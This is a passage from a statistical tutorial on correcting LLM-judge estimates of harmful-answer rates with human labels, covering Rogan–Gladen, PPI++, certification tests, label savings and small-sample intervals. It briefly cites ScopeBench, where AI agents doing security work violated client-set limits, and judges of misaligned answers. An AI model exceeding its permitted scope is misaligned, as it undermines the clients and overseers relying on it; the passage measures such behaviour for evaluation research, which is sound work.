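The three terms in the bracket measure the noise in the pool average, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the running example, with 40 harmful and 360 harmless labels, they add up to 0.000158. Dividing by 0.75² gives a variance of 0.000281, which is a standard error of 1.68 points. The 400 human labels alone give a standard error of 1.50 points, so the laboratory would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge's verdicts.

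One reason is that the correction divides by 0.75. When the harmful rate changes by one point, the flag rate changes by only 0.75 points, so converting the flag rate back into a harmful rate enlarges any error in it by a third. The other reason is that the method uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It does not directly use the fact that 44 of 400 randomly chosen answers were harmful, which is the entire basis of the human-only estimate.

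The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for a true rate of 10%, 400 labels and a pool of 9,600.

| Sensitivity, specificity | J | Human labels only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.80, 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 2.29 | 1.25 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 12.5 | 1.49 |

The choice of method hardly matters when the judge is excellent. With a poor judge, Rogan–Gladen becomes useless, while PPI++ falls back on the human labels.

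The correction can be unreliable when the error rates come from a small sample, even if the test is accurate. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, but the specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. One more false positive among the 32 would have made the estimate negative.

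AI evaluations have the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines how often AI systems recommend items that are not in a catalogue. On its film data, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, describes a judge that sometimes flagged nothing. When that happens, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

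Sometimes the correction changes little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-on instructions for AI agents, corrected its rate of vulnerable skills from 26.1% to 26.5%, because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. But the error rates came from 200 hand-checked skills, and that sample size alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction.

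### An interval, and how to split the labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend Rogan–Gladen for AI judges and supply a better confidence interval. The original one relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. One obvious failure occurs when the judge makes no mistakes on a small sample. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, tested whether AI agents doing security work stay within the limits set by the client, and an audit found that their judge had missed none of 36 violations. The plain formula would treat its sensitivity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty. (Caldwell and colleagues report their corrected rates as a sensitivity analysis beside the uncorrected ones.)

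Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so 36 out of 36 becomes 37 out of 38, or 0.974. They also add about two successes and two failures to the judge's verdicts on the pool, recompute the variance and shift the center of the interval slightly. For the laboratory's sample, this gives an interval of 5.4% to 12.6%, a little wider than the 7.9% to 14.1% from the human labels alone. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 human labels, coverage stayed close to 95% at every true rate from 0% to 100%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles the same uncertainty by drawing 200,000 plausible combinations of target rate and error rates. With this uncertainty included, the corrected difference between the two conditions it compares could be zero.

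Since sensitivity depends only on harmful answers and specificity only on harmless ones, an evaluator can choose how many of each to label. Lee and colleagues first collect a pilot of, say, 10 answers of each kind and estimate the error rates. When both rates are close to 1, the shortest interval comes from a ratio of about

n0/n1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

In the running example, this ratio is 7 × √(0.05/0.20) = 3.5, or about 311 harmless and 89 harmful answers. The standard error would be 1.65 points, compared with 1.94 for an equal split. But a simple random sample would already contain about 360 harmless and 40 harmful answers and give a standard error of 1.68, so the improvement over it is only 0.03 points.

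It is also hard to choose answers by label before anyone has labeled them. Choosing by the judge's verdict instead makes the correction invalid. Suppose the laboratory labels 200 flagged and 200 cleared answers. The sample then contains too few misses and too many false alarms, so the sensitivity appears to be 0.97 and the specificity 0.73. The corrected harmful rate would be −21%. Splitting the sample by label makes sense when a laboratory already has a stock of answers whose labels it knows.

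In such a case Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over plain PPI. Suppose 30% of the answers in that stock are harmful, compared with 10% for the new model. The judge underestimates the harmful rate on the stock by 2.5 points, so plain PPI would add 2.5 points to the judge's 12.5% estimate for the new model and report 15%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets of answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations where the true rate was 50% and the rate in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. It depends on the judge misclassifying harmful answers equally often in both sets, and harmless answers equally often in both sets. As Fiedler notes, the same assumption would allow laboratories to reuse error rates from one model to the next.

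### When the correction beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues ask when m human labels do more good measuring the judge than estimating the rate directly. They state the answer in terms of θ, q1 and q0, but for large samples it simplifies. With an unlimited pool, the Rogan–Gladen variance equals

[Var(Y)/n] × (1 − ρ²)/ρ².

This is smaller than the human-only variance, Var(Y)/n, exactly when the squared correlation ρ² is above one half. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.46, slightly below that threshold. PPI++ has a variance of [Var(Y)/n] × (1 − ρ²), so in large samples its variance is smaller than the human-only variance whenever ρ² is positive.

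Suppose a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both are 0.85, Rogan–Gladen never beats the human labels. At 0.90 it beats them for true rates between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95 for rates between 6% and 94%. For it to beat them at a harmful rate of 1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to exceed 0.99. Alignment evaluators mostly care about low rates, so the method suits them poorly.

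Lee and colleagues also placed seven judge models on this map, using human preferences from Chatbot Arena. None passed, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini passed on AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the comparisons labelled, the correction still brought the average error for six models close to zero. Its 95% intervals had coverage of 95% to 99%, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

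### The best use of a verdict

Rogan–Gladen relies on how often the judge flags an answer that people call harmful. Chen and colleagues show that the best estimator instead uses how often people call an answer harmful when the judge flags it. In general, this quantity is E[Y|Ŷ], the average human label among answers with a given judge score.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. In the labelled sample, people called 35 of the 56 answers the judge flagged harmful (62.5%), and 9 of the 344 it cleared (2.6%). Among all 10,000 answers, the judge flags 1,256 and clears 8,744. The expected number of harmful answers is therefore 785 among the flagged and 229 among the cleared, or 10.1% of all answers.

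The same idea covers the PPI family. Let g(Ŷ) be a prediction of the human label from the judge's score. The estimate is

(average of g(Ŷ) over all answers) + (average of Y − g(Ŷ) over the labelled sample).

The second part corrects the prediction's average error. This correction is zero in the calculation by hand because those predictions match the labelled sample exactly. Plain PPI uses g(Ŷ) = Ŷ, which amounts to predicting that people call every flagged answer harmful and every cleared answer harmless. PPI++ uses the line λŶ. Setting g(Ŷ) to E[Y|Ŷ] gives the smallest variance.

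A yes-or-no judge gives only two scores, so a straight line can always match the average human label at each score. The line's height doesn't matter, because a constant cancels between the two parts of the formula. Tuned PPI++ is therefore efficient for yes-or-no verdicts, meaning that no other method has a smaller variance in large samples. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) draws the same conclusion and calls the factor 1 − ρ² a fundamental limit on how much predictions can help. The limit applies to methods that see only the verdict, so an evaluator who also knows each answer's topic or length may be able to predict the human label better and get below it.

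Chen and colleagues also consider maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed counts most probable. Like Rogan–Gladen, it describes the judge by its error rates, but it also uses the number of harmful answers in the labelled sample, which makes it as efficient as PPI++. For any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, plain PPI is less efficient than these two methods, and Rogan–Gladen is the least efficient.

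Chen and colleagues confirmed the order in simulations of 2,000 answers each, with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. The corrected methods generally reached their stated coverage, and Rogan–Gladen often exceeded it because its intervals were so wide. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, its intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With 20 labels, the rarer class could have about three examples, and the typical error in the estimated sensitivity was then 0.3.

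PPI++ can be improved on when scores take more than two values. In another simulation, the judge sorted answers into categories 1, 2 and 3, while people gave scores on a continuous scale. When the average human scores in the categories were 1, 2 and 3, all the corrected methods did equally well. Chen and colleagues then raised the third average step by step to 9, so that no straight line fitted the three points. The intervals still had correct coverage but now differed in width. For averages of 1, 2 and 9 and an unlimited pool, the formulas show that, compared with an interval based on the true averages, the PPI++ interval is about 1.7 times as wide and the plain PPI interval is three times as wide.

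With three categories, the laboratory can compute the average human label in each. For finer scores it needs to fit a curve, and with few labels a flexible curve will partly fit noise. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses isotonic regression, which assumes only that the expected human score never falls as the judge's score rises.

The example with real data is less encouraging. It uses 414 to 494 human votes for each of three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. J was only 0.14 to 0.46. Chen and colleagues kept a random tenth of the votes as the labelled sample and repeated this 1,000 times. Coverage for the raw judge average was nearly perfect in one case and zero in others. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for the efficient methods, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which makes the last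 almost useless for estimating a win rate. The standard formula gives an interval of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the judges do not seem to have helped, which is not very surprising with judges this weak and so few labels.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs a decision more than an estimate, such as whether a model's harmful rate is low enough for release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's error rates to build a test for this. The test assumes that the true harmful rate is at or above a limit α, and certifies the model only if the data contradict this assumption strongly enough. It is meant to keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model at or below 5%.

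Suppose the limit is 15%. If a model were exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.059 + 0.736 × 0.15, or 16.9%, of its answers, based on the estimated error rates. The test subtracts a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, which includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The margin here is 2.4 points, so a model passes if the judge flags less than 14.6% of its answers (figures are rounded). The judge flags 12.5%, so this model passes. With fewer human labels, the margin would be larger and the same model might fail.

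Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract that their test controls false certification in finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may be less precise when there are very few labels or failures are rare. The test also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge has the same error rates on both sets of answers.

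It is not the most powerful test either. With 400 labels and the usual judge, a model with a true rate of 10% would earn the certificate about 85% of the time under this test, about 92% under a test on the human labels alone, and more than 99% under one based on PPI++. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. Their test beat one on the human labels alone when the judge was good, but the PPI versions usually beat their test.

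What they offer in exchange is a diagnosis. Error rates show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, and the developer can use them to choose between judges or prompts. In one comparison on toxic comments, combining several prompts raised sensitivity and lowered false alarms, which made it easier to certify a safe model. (The developer must make such choices on separate labels, or the 5% no longer holds.)

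Feng and colleagues also compare their test with an ideal version that knows the error rates exactly, and none of the practical methods matched it. In the running example, knowing the error rates would reduce the Rogan–Gladen standard error from 1.68 to 0.45 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from not knowing the judge's error rates precisely, so outside knowledge about the judge would help a lot.

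### Limiting the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This range could come from outside knowledge, but the paper's main method computes it from the labelled sample as a 75% credible interval, which contains the error rate with 75% probability given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. For the laboratory's sample, sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.71 and 0.85, and the false-alarm rate between about 5% and 8%. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives 0.77 and 5.2%, so the limits would not change the estimates. They matter when using the pool moves the estimates further from those based on the labelled sample alone, which happens most easily with few labels.

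On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the limits reduced the mean squared error, which combines variance and squared bias, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about as much as roughly 10% more labels would. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the chatbot answers when labels were scarce.

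Assumptions about the judge's error rates can bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case where the evaluator fixes the error rates at single values. Correct values reduce the variance, but wrong ones cause a bias that remains however many answers people label, so ordinary maximum likelihood is more accurate once there are enough human labels. For rare failures, the false-alarm rate matters most. When 10% of answers are harmful, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes nine times as much bias as an equally large error in the assumed sensitivity.

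The analysis does not cover limits computed from the same labels used in the estimate. The method may well give a better point estimate when labels are scarce, but a 95% interval around it is not guaranteed to have 95% coverage. For a published rate, PPI++ is the safer choice unless the developer has good independent evidence about the judge.

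## How many human labels a judge can save

A laboratory that is deciding whether to use a judge will want to know how many human labels it can replace. The average of m human labels has a variance of Var(Y)/m. PPI++ with n labels and a pool of N answers has a variance of

[Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)],

where ρ is again the correlation between judge verdicts and human labels. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

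effective sample size = n/[1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)].

In the running example, ρ² is 0.463 and N/(n + N) is 0.96, so the 400 labels are worth 720. (Arawjo gives the same formula with N standing for all answers, including the labelled ones, so the fraction becomes 1 − n/N.)

Scoring more answers moves the fraction towards 1 and the effective sample size towards n/(1 − ρ²), which is 745 here. Most of the gain comes from the first 4,000 answers. The effective sample size would be 520 with a pool of 400 answers, 691 with 4,000 and 715 with 8,000. In the simulations in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the gains also levelled off once the pool was 10 to 20 times as large as the labelled sample. Beyond that point, raising the effective sample size much further takes a better judge or more human labels.

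With a large pool, the share of labels saved is ρ², so a ρ² of 0.9 cuts the number needed to a tenth. But a very good judge needs a very large pool to reach this saving, because the noise in the pool average becomes the main source of error. The same paper plans a study to detect a 10-point shift in the difference between the shares of two types of pancreatic cell. Without predictions, biologists would have to label 785 cells. With a pool of 500 cells, predictions with a ρ² of 0.98 reduced this to 306, while an unlimited pool would have reduced it to fewer than 20.

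### Which judge errors cost the most

For yes-or-no verdicts, the covariance between judge and human labels is θ(1 − θ)J, where J is Youden's J. The squared correlation is therefore

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J²/[p(1 − p)],

where p is the share of answers the judge flags. The next table uses this formula to give the share of human labels that a judge saves when the pool is large.

| Sensitivity, specificity | Harmful rate 50% | Harmful rate 10% | Harmful rate 1% |
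|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.99 | 89% | 85% | 46% |
| 0.80, 0.95 | 58% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.80, 0.90 | 49% | 31% | 5% |

The savings drop sharply when harmful answers are rare because false alarms far outnumber real cases. At a harmful rate of 1%, people would agree with only about one in seven of the middle judge's harmful flags, so a flag is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is harmful.

A judge's agreement rate with people is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. In the running example, the harmful rate is 10% and the judge disagrees with people on 6.5% of answers. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the judge would save 56% of the labels. If they were all misses, it would save 33%. The usual judge makes both kinds of error and saves 46%. The judge that makes only false alarms saves the most labels, but it is also one of the most biased, since its labels give a harmful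 rate of 16.5%. PPI++ removes this bias, and the judge is still useful because every answer it clears is harmless, which leaves uncertainty only about the small group it flags. For estimating a low harmful rate, a strict judge is therefore better than a lenient one with the same agreement rate.

A judge can have high agreement with people and no bias, yet still be useless. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful and a judge flags a random 10% without reading them. It reports the correct harmful rate and agrees with people 82% of the time, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs. At a harmful rate of 1%, a judge that flags a random 1% reaches 98% agreement. Dorner and colleagues prove that such judges exist at every level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%. The evaluator can't make use of the lack of bias, because establishing it takes as many human labels as measuring the harmful rate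 directly.

Youden's J is more informative. Dorner and colleagues show that, for a judge that does better than chance, ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and J. They state this using the average of sensitivity and specificity, an equivalent measure. A judge with a J of 0.3 therefore can't save more than 30% of the labels, whatever the harmful rate. For the real judges they examined, the savings were much closer to the lower limit than the upper.

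When the verdicts are yes or no, the square of Cohen's kappa also gives a quick estimate of ρ². For a judge that does better than chance, ρ² is at least kappa squared, and the two are equal when the judge flags as many answers as people do. In the running example, kappa is 0.675 and its square is 0.456, close to the true ρ² of 0.463.

### The factor-two limit

For yes-or-no verdicts, no method has a smaller variance than tuned PPI++ in large samples, and Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method does in small samples either. They calculate the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, for an evaluator who knows neither the target rate nor the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The bound equals the variance of PPI++ with the best weight, so no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²).

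Their main theorem limits ρ². Let b be the model's success rate, the share of its answers that people consider good. In a test of harmfulness, b is 1 − θ. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels, however many answers it scores.

Dorner and colleagues prove this with a long calculation, but a short argument gives the same limit. Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of answers, the judge agrees with people on 90% or fewer, and someone has to guess each human label from the judge's verdict alone. They will be wrong at least 10% of the time if they follow the judge, and exactly 10% of the time if they always guess "good". Doing the opposite of either is wrong at least half the time, so no rule gets the error below 10%.

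Among answers that received the same verdict, let m be the share for which the best guess is wrong. Since m is at most one half, the variance of the human labels in this group, m(1 − m), is at least m/2. Averaged over both verdicts, the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is at least 0.10/2 = 0.05. The total variance is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so at least five ninths of it is unexplained and ρ² is at most four ninths. For a general success rate b, the unexplained share is at least 1/(2b), which is never less than half.

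Some judges reach this limit. Suppose that, out of every 100 answers, a judge flags as bad all 10 bad ones and 10 of the 90 good ones. Its ρ² is exactly 4/9, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge.

The same reasoning applies to better judges. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model has failures, with ε below 1, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2/ε. The limit is 4 when ε is 0.5 and 20 when ε is 0.1. The usual judge errs on 6.5% of answers and the model fails on 10%, so ε is 0.65 and the limit is about 3.1. The actual factor is lower, at 1.86, because the limit assumes the best possible arrangement of errors.

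The worst case for evaluators is the exam from earlier, where the judge's own answers serve as the key for models that are strictly better than it. ρ² is about 0.009 for both models in that example, so the judge saves less than 1% of the labels. In general, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge in this position can't multiply the effective number of human labels by more than 1.125.

### Tests with real judges

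Dorner and colleagues measured ρ² on several benchmarks and converted it into the largest possible multiplier. On MMLU, they again used the judge's own answers as the answer key. The multiplier stayed below two, often far below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below two even when the judge was somewhat better than the model under test, where the theorem allows larger savings.

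On MT-Bench, experts and GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers from six models. The multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the multiplier stayed below two even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

A yes-or-no verdict discards the judge's uncertainty, so Dorner and colleagues also tried soft scores, using the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to the answer chosen by the model under test. Soft scores helped for every model they evaluated, but the multiplier stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. It rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. They also prove a version of the factor-two limit for PPI++ with soft scores, defining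 the judge's agreement as the average probability it assigns to the human verdict after calibration.

These judges are old, and MMLU is an unfavourable test because the judge has to solve each problem itself. In newer results, the savings depend heavily on what people are labelling. They still look small for preferences. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena had a ρ² above one half, so none would have halved the number of labels. In the match-ups that Chen and colleagues studied, J was at most 0.46. Since ρ² can't exceed J, even the best case would have saved less than half of the labels, and probably much less.

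Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge of misaligned answers, and the squared correlation (ρ²) between its verdicts and the human labels was 0.76. At that level, each human label would be worth about four labels used without a judge. This estimate depends on only ten disagreements with the human labels, and twice as many in the same proportions would lower ρ² to about 0.54. Still, 0.76 is well above what the judges of 2024 achieved, which suggests that the factor-two limit need not apply to some of the tests that matter for alignment.

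### When judging is easier than doing

Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge. Many alignment tests seem to meet the first condition. For example, recognizing that an answer contains instructions for making a weapon is usually easier than writing them.

But the theorem depends on how the judge's disagreement rate compares with the model's failure rate, not on how capable the two models are. A model can have a very low failure rate on a harmfulness test just by refusing. In the data of Liu and colleagues, people called 14.7% of the answers misaligned and the judge was wrong on 3.1%, so ε was about 0.21, which left room for a large saving. If the same judge kept its sensitivity and specificity on a model that misbehaved 1% of the time, ρ² would fall from 0.76 to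 about 0.37. At 0.1%, it would be about 0.06.

Anthropic reports a harmless-response rate of 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 on single-turn harmful requests. If human labelers found the same rate, a judge would have to misjudge fewer than 3.66% of the responses to have any chance of saving more than half of the human labels. As models get safer, saving that many labels gets harder, even if the responses are no harder to judge.

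The theorem also assumes that people label a simple random sample. An evaluator can get better results by labelling some answers more often than others, with known probabilities. Dividing the answers into groups and correcting each one separately can also help if the judge is better than the model in some groups. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the multiplier was higher in most subjects than overall but below two in all of them. The multiplier exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, and in only one when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

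The theorem also assumes that the estimator uses only the verdicts, with no other information such as an answer's topic, and that the evaluator starts from scratch with every model. Reusing the judge's error rates from earlier models could save far more labels, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on the new model.

The limit applies to any cheap substitute for the real labels. For example, it applies to crowdworkers' ratings when a laboratory cares about experts' verdicts.

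### Planning the number of labels

An evaluator should decide how many labels to collect before starting, which calls for a power analysis. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size Δ if it is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, this requires a standard error of

S = Δ/(1.96 + 0.84).

With human labels alone, the required number is Var(Y)/S². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* sets the variance of PPI++ equal to S² and solves for n, with the size of the pool fixed:

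n = {Var(Y) − S²N + √[(Var(Y) − S²N)² + 4S²N × Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²)]}/(2S²).

When the pool is large, this is close to (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/S². An evaluator who wants an interval of a certain width instead of a test can use the same formula, with S equal to half the width divided by 1.96.

Suppose the laboratory wants to show that its model's harmful rate is below 12%, and the true rate is 10%. The difference is 2 points, so S is 0.71 points. Without a judge, the laboratory would need 1,766 human labels. With the usual judge, it would need 1,028 if the pool is 9,600 and 949 if the pool is unlimited. The judge saves hundreds of labels, but the 400 the laboratory collected would be too few.

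The formula requires a value for ρ² before the study begins. An evaluator can estimate it from a small pilot sample, or from the judge's sensitivity and specificity and a guess at the harmful rate. Both sources can be far off, so it makes sense to try several plausible values. In simulations with 1,000 repetitions per setting, the planned power was mostly close to the actual power. It was about 10% too high in the worst yes-or-no cases, which had only 20 labels and a very accurate predictor. Very skewed scores also caused larger errors in small samples.

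The paper's medical examples show how much the savings depend on ρ². To detect a difference of 4 mmHg in average blood pressure, researchers would need 187 measurements without predictions. Models based on age and other patient data had a ρ² of 0.22 to 0.26 and reduced the number to between 142 and 149. To detect a one-percentage-point change in the share of skin images showing melanoma, which was 1.8%, researchers would need 1,334 confirmed diagnoses without predictions. Although the best image model would rank a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time, ρ² was below 0.05 for every model, and the required number of diagnoses fell only to 1,296. An evaluator looking for rare misbehaviour with a mediocre judge should expect similarly small savings.

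Arawjo offers simpler thresholds, based on simulations with 1,000 judge-scored items. The simulations measured how many human labels a test without a judge would need to match the power of a PPI-corrected test.

| ρ² | Limit from the formula | Simulated multiplier | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | as low as 1.06 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.57 on average, at least 1.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | about 2.3 | not given |

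Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. This is reasonable for small studies, where estimating the weight λ uses up part of the benefit and someone has to build and check the judge. But the 0.2 threshold is arbitrary. If a laboratory already has a judge and 400 human labels, a ρ² of 0.2 could make those labels as informative as almost 500, which may be well worth it. Arawjo also recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition and reporting ρ² and the effective sample size along with the usual measures of agreement. Reporting ρ² and the effective sample size would clearly improve on current practice, because readers can't work out the savings from an agreement rate.

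### Comparing models and choosing a judge

Comparing two models takes more labels than measuring one. Suppose the laboratory wants to detect a 2-point difference between two models whose harmful rates are near 10%, using a separate random sample of answers for each. With human labels alone, it would need about 3,530 per model. The usual judge with a large pool would reduce this to about 1,900. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many labels in either case.

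A paired design can reduce the number of human labels needed to compare two models. People label both models' answers to the same prompts, and the evaluator applies PPI++ to the difference between the two labels. Some prompts are more likely than others to produce bad answers from any model, and taking differences removes this shared variation. In this design, ρ is the correlation between the human difference and the judge's difference, which can be higher or lower than the correlation for either model alone.

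Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared the two designs on six machine-translation datasets. With PPI++, using separate passages for the two systems instead of the same ones increased the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. Pairing helped less than it did with human labels alone, because the automatic metrics tracked differences between translations less well than individual scores. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, the average correlation was 0.43 for individual scores and 0.25 for differences. So a judge that saves many labels when measuring one model may save far fewer in a paired comparison, even though pairing is still the better design.

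Gao and colleagues use this correlation to rank automatic metrics by how many human labels they save. Their Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is the squared correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores for a pair of translation systems, averaged over all pairs. A ratio of 0.15 means that, with a large pool, the metric saves about 15% of the human labels on average.

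To check the ratio against actual savings, they repeatedly drew samples from the data and counted how many labels each method needed to reach 80% power. Across the metrics in each dataset, the correlation between the ratio and the total number of labels saved was 0.86 to 0.99. The correlation is not perfect, partly because a metric can't save many labels when two systems are so different that a few human labels are enough to tell them apart.

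The savings were small. On English–German translations from 2022, the best metric, a version of MetricX trained on human ratings, saved 15.5% of the human labels. BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, saved 1.3%. On English–Russian, the best metric saved 13.5% and BLEU 1.4%.

The ranking also differed from the usual one, which is based on the correlation between systems' average metric scores and their average human scores. On English–German, the metric COMET-20 came third of 31 by the usual measure, with a correlation of 0.96, but tenth by labels saved, at only 9%. COMET-QE came 28th by the usual measure but 14th by labels saved. The usual measure averages over more than a thousand passages, which mostly cancels random errors on single passages but not a constant preference for one system. PPI++ corrects for the constant preference, but the random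 errors reduce ρ².

Gao and colleagues tested only machine translation, and the savings they found may not carry over to alignment. But a laboratory can compute the ratio for its own judges from a pilot sample in which people have labelled several models' answers to the same prompts. If it plans to correct the scores, it should choose the judge that saves the most human labels, even if another judge agrees with people more often.

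## What a 95% interval promises with small samples and many comparisons

The intervals so far extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of an estimate. They have 95% coverage when there are many labels and the evaluator makes a single comparison, planned in advance. But alignment evaluators often have 30 labels per condition and make dozens of comparisons.

### What an evaluator may claim

The usual 95% interval has an asymptotic guarantee. As the number of labels grows, the distribution of an average approaches a normal curve and the interval's coverage approaches 95%, but that coverage isn't guaranteed for any particular number of labels. The laboratory's PPI++ interval of 7.7% to 12.4% has this kind of guarantee, so the laboratory can claim that intervals built this way contain the target rate in about 95% of repetitions, as long as 400 labels are enough for the normal approximation.

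A finite-sample guarantee holds at every n. For yes-or-no labels, the Clopper–Pearson interval achieves this with exact binomial probabilities. For 44 harmful answers out of 400 it runs from 8.1% to 14.5%, hardly wider than the normal interval of 7.9% to 14.1%. For other scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of

√[ln(2/0.05)/(2n)],

or 6.8 points with 400 labels. This is expensive, and it gets worse with a judge. The correction Y − Ŷ runs from −1 to 1, and doubling the range doubles the half-width. Sharper bounds exploit a low variance, but they need large samples to pay off. A laboratory that wants a guarantee at every n may therefore do best with the exact interval on its human labels alone, published next to the narrower PPI++ interval.

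Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a single human rating instead of an average. The laboratory takes n answers with human ratings and sorts the judge's errors on them from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, it picks the error in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, and calls it q. The interval for a new answer is the judge's score plus or minus q. If the new answer comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the human rating falls inside the interval with a probability of at least 95%. This requires at least 19 labels, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list.

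The 95% is an average over all answers, so it can hide failures on the important ones. The judge in the running example agrees with people on 93.5% of answers. At a target of 90% and with many labels, q is 0, so each interval contains only the judge's verdict. That meets the target, but the interval misses the human label for 20% of the harmful answers. At a target of 95%, q is 1 and every interval contains both verdicts. An evaluator could use conformal intervals on a finer scale to decide which scores to double-check, but even ten thousand of these intervals don't provide an interval for the harmful rate.

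Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, averaged the endpoints of conformal intervals from three judge models and recalibrated the result on separate data. The tests used summaries and reasoning problems, with a coverage target of 90%. Some conformal methods reached the target with wide intervals, while others gave narrower intervals whose coverage often fell below 85%. Liu split the data at random, which should satisfy the main condition of the coverage proof, so the shortfalls suggest that something else in those methods violated that condition, perhaps using the calibration data twice.

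### Too few labels for the normal curve

With few labels, the ordinary interval for an average can have much less than 95% coverage, even without an AI judge. Suppose the true harmful rate is 10% and people label 30 answers. If they find no harmful answers, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0%. If they find one, the interval ends at 9.8%, just below the true rate. The interval misses the true rate in both cases, which together happen 18% of the time. Its actual coverage is 81%.

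The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate rate θ instead of the observed rate. It contains every θ within 1.96√(θ(1 − θ)/n) of the observed rate. In the same example, its coverage is 97%. Arawjo simulated both intervals and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, for true rates from 2% to 98%. The table gives the average coverage of each method.

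| Labels | Normal interval | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |

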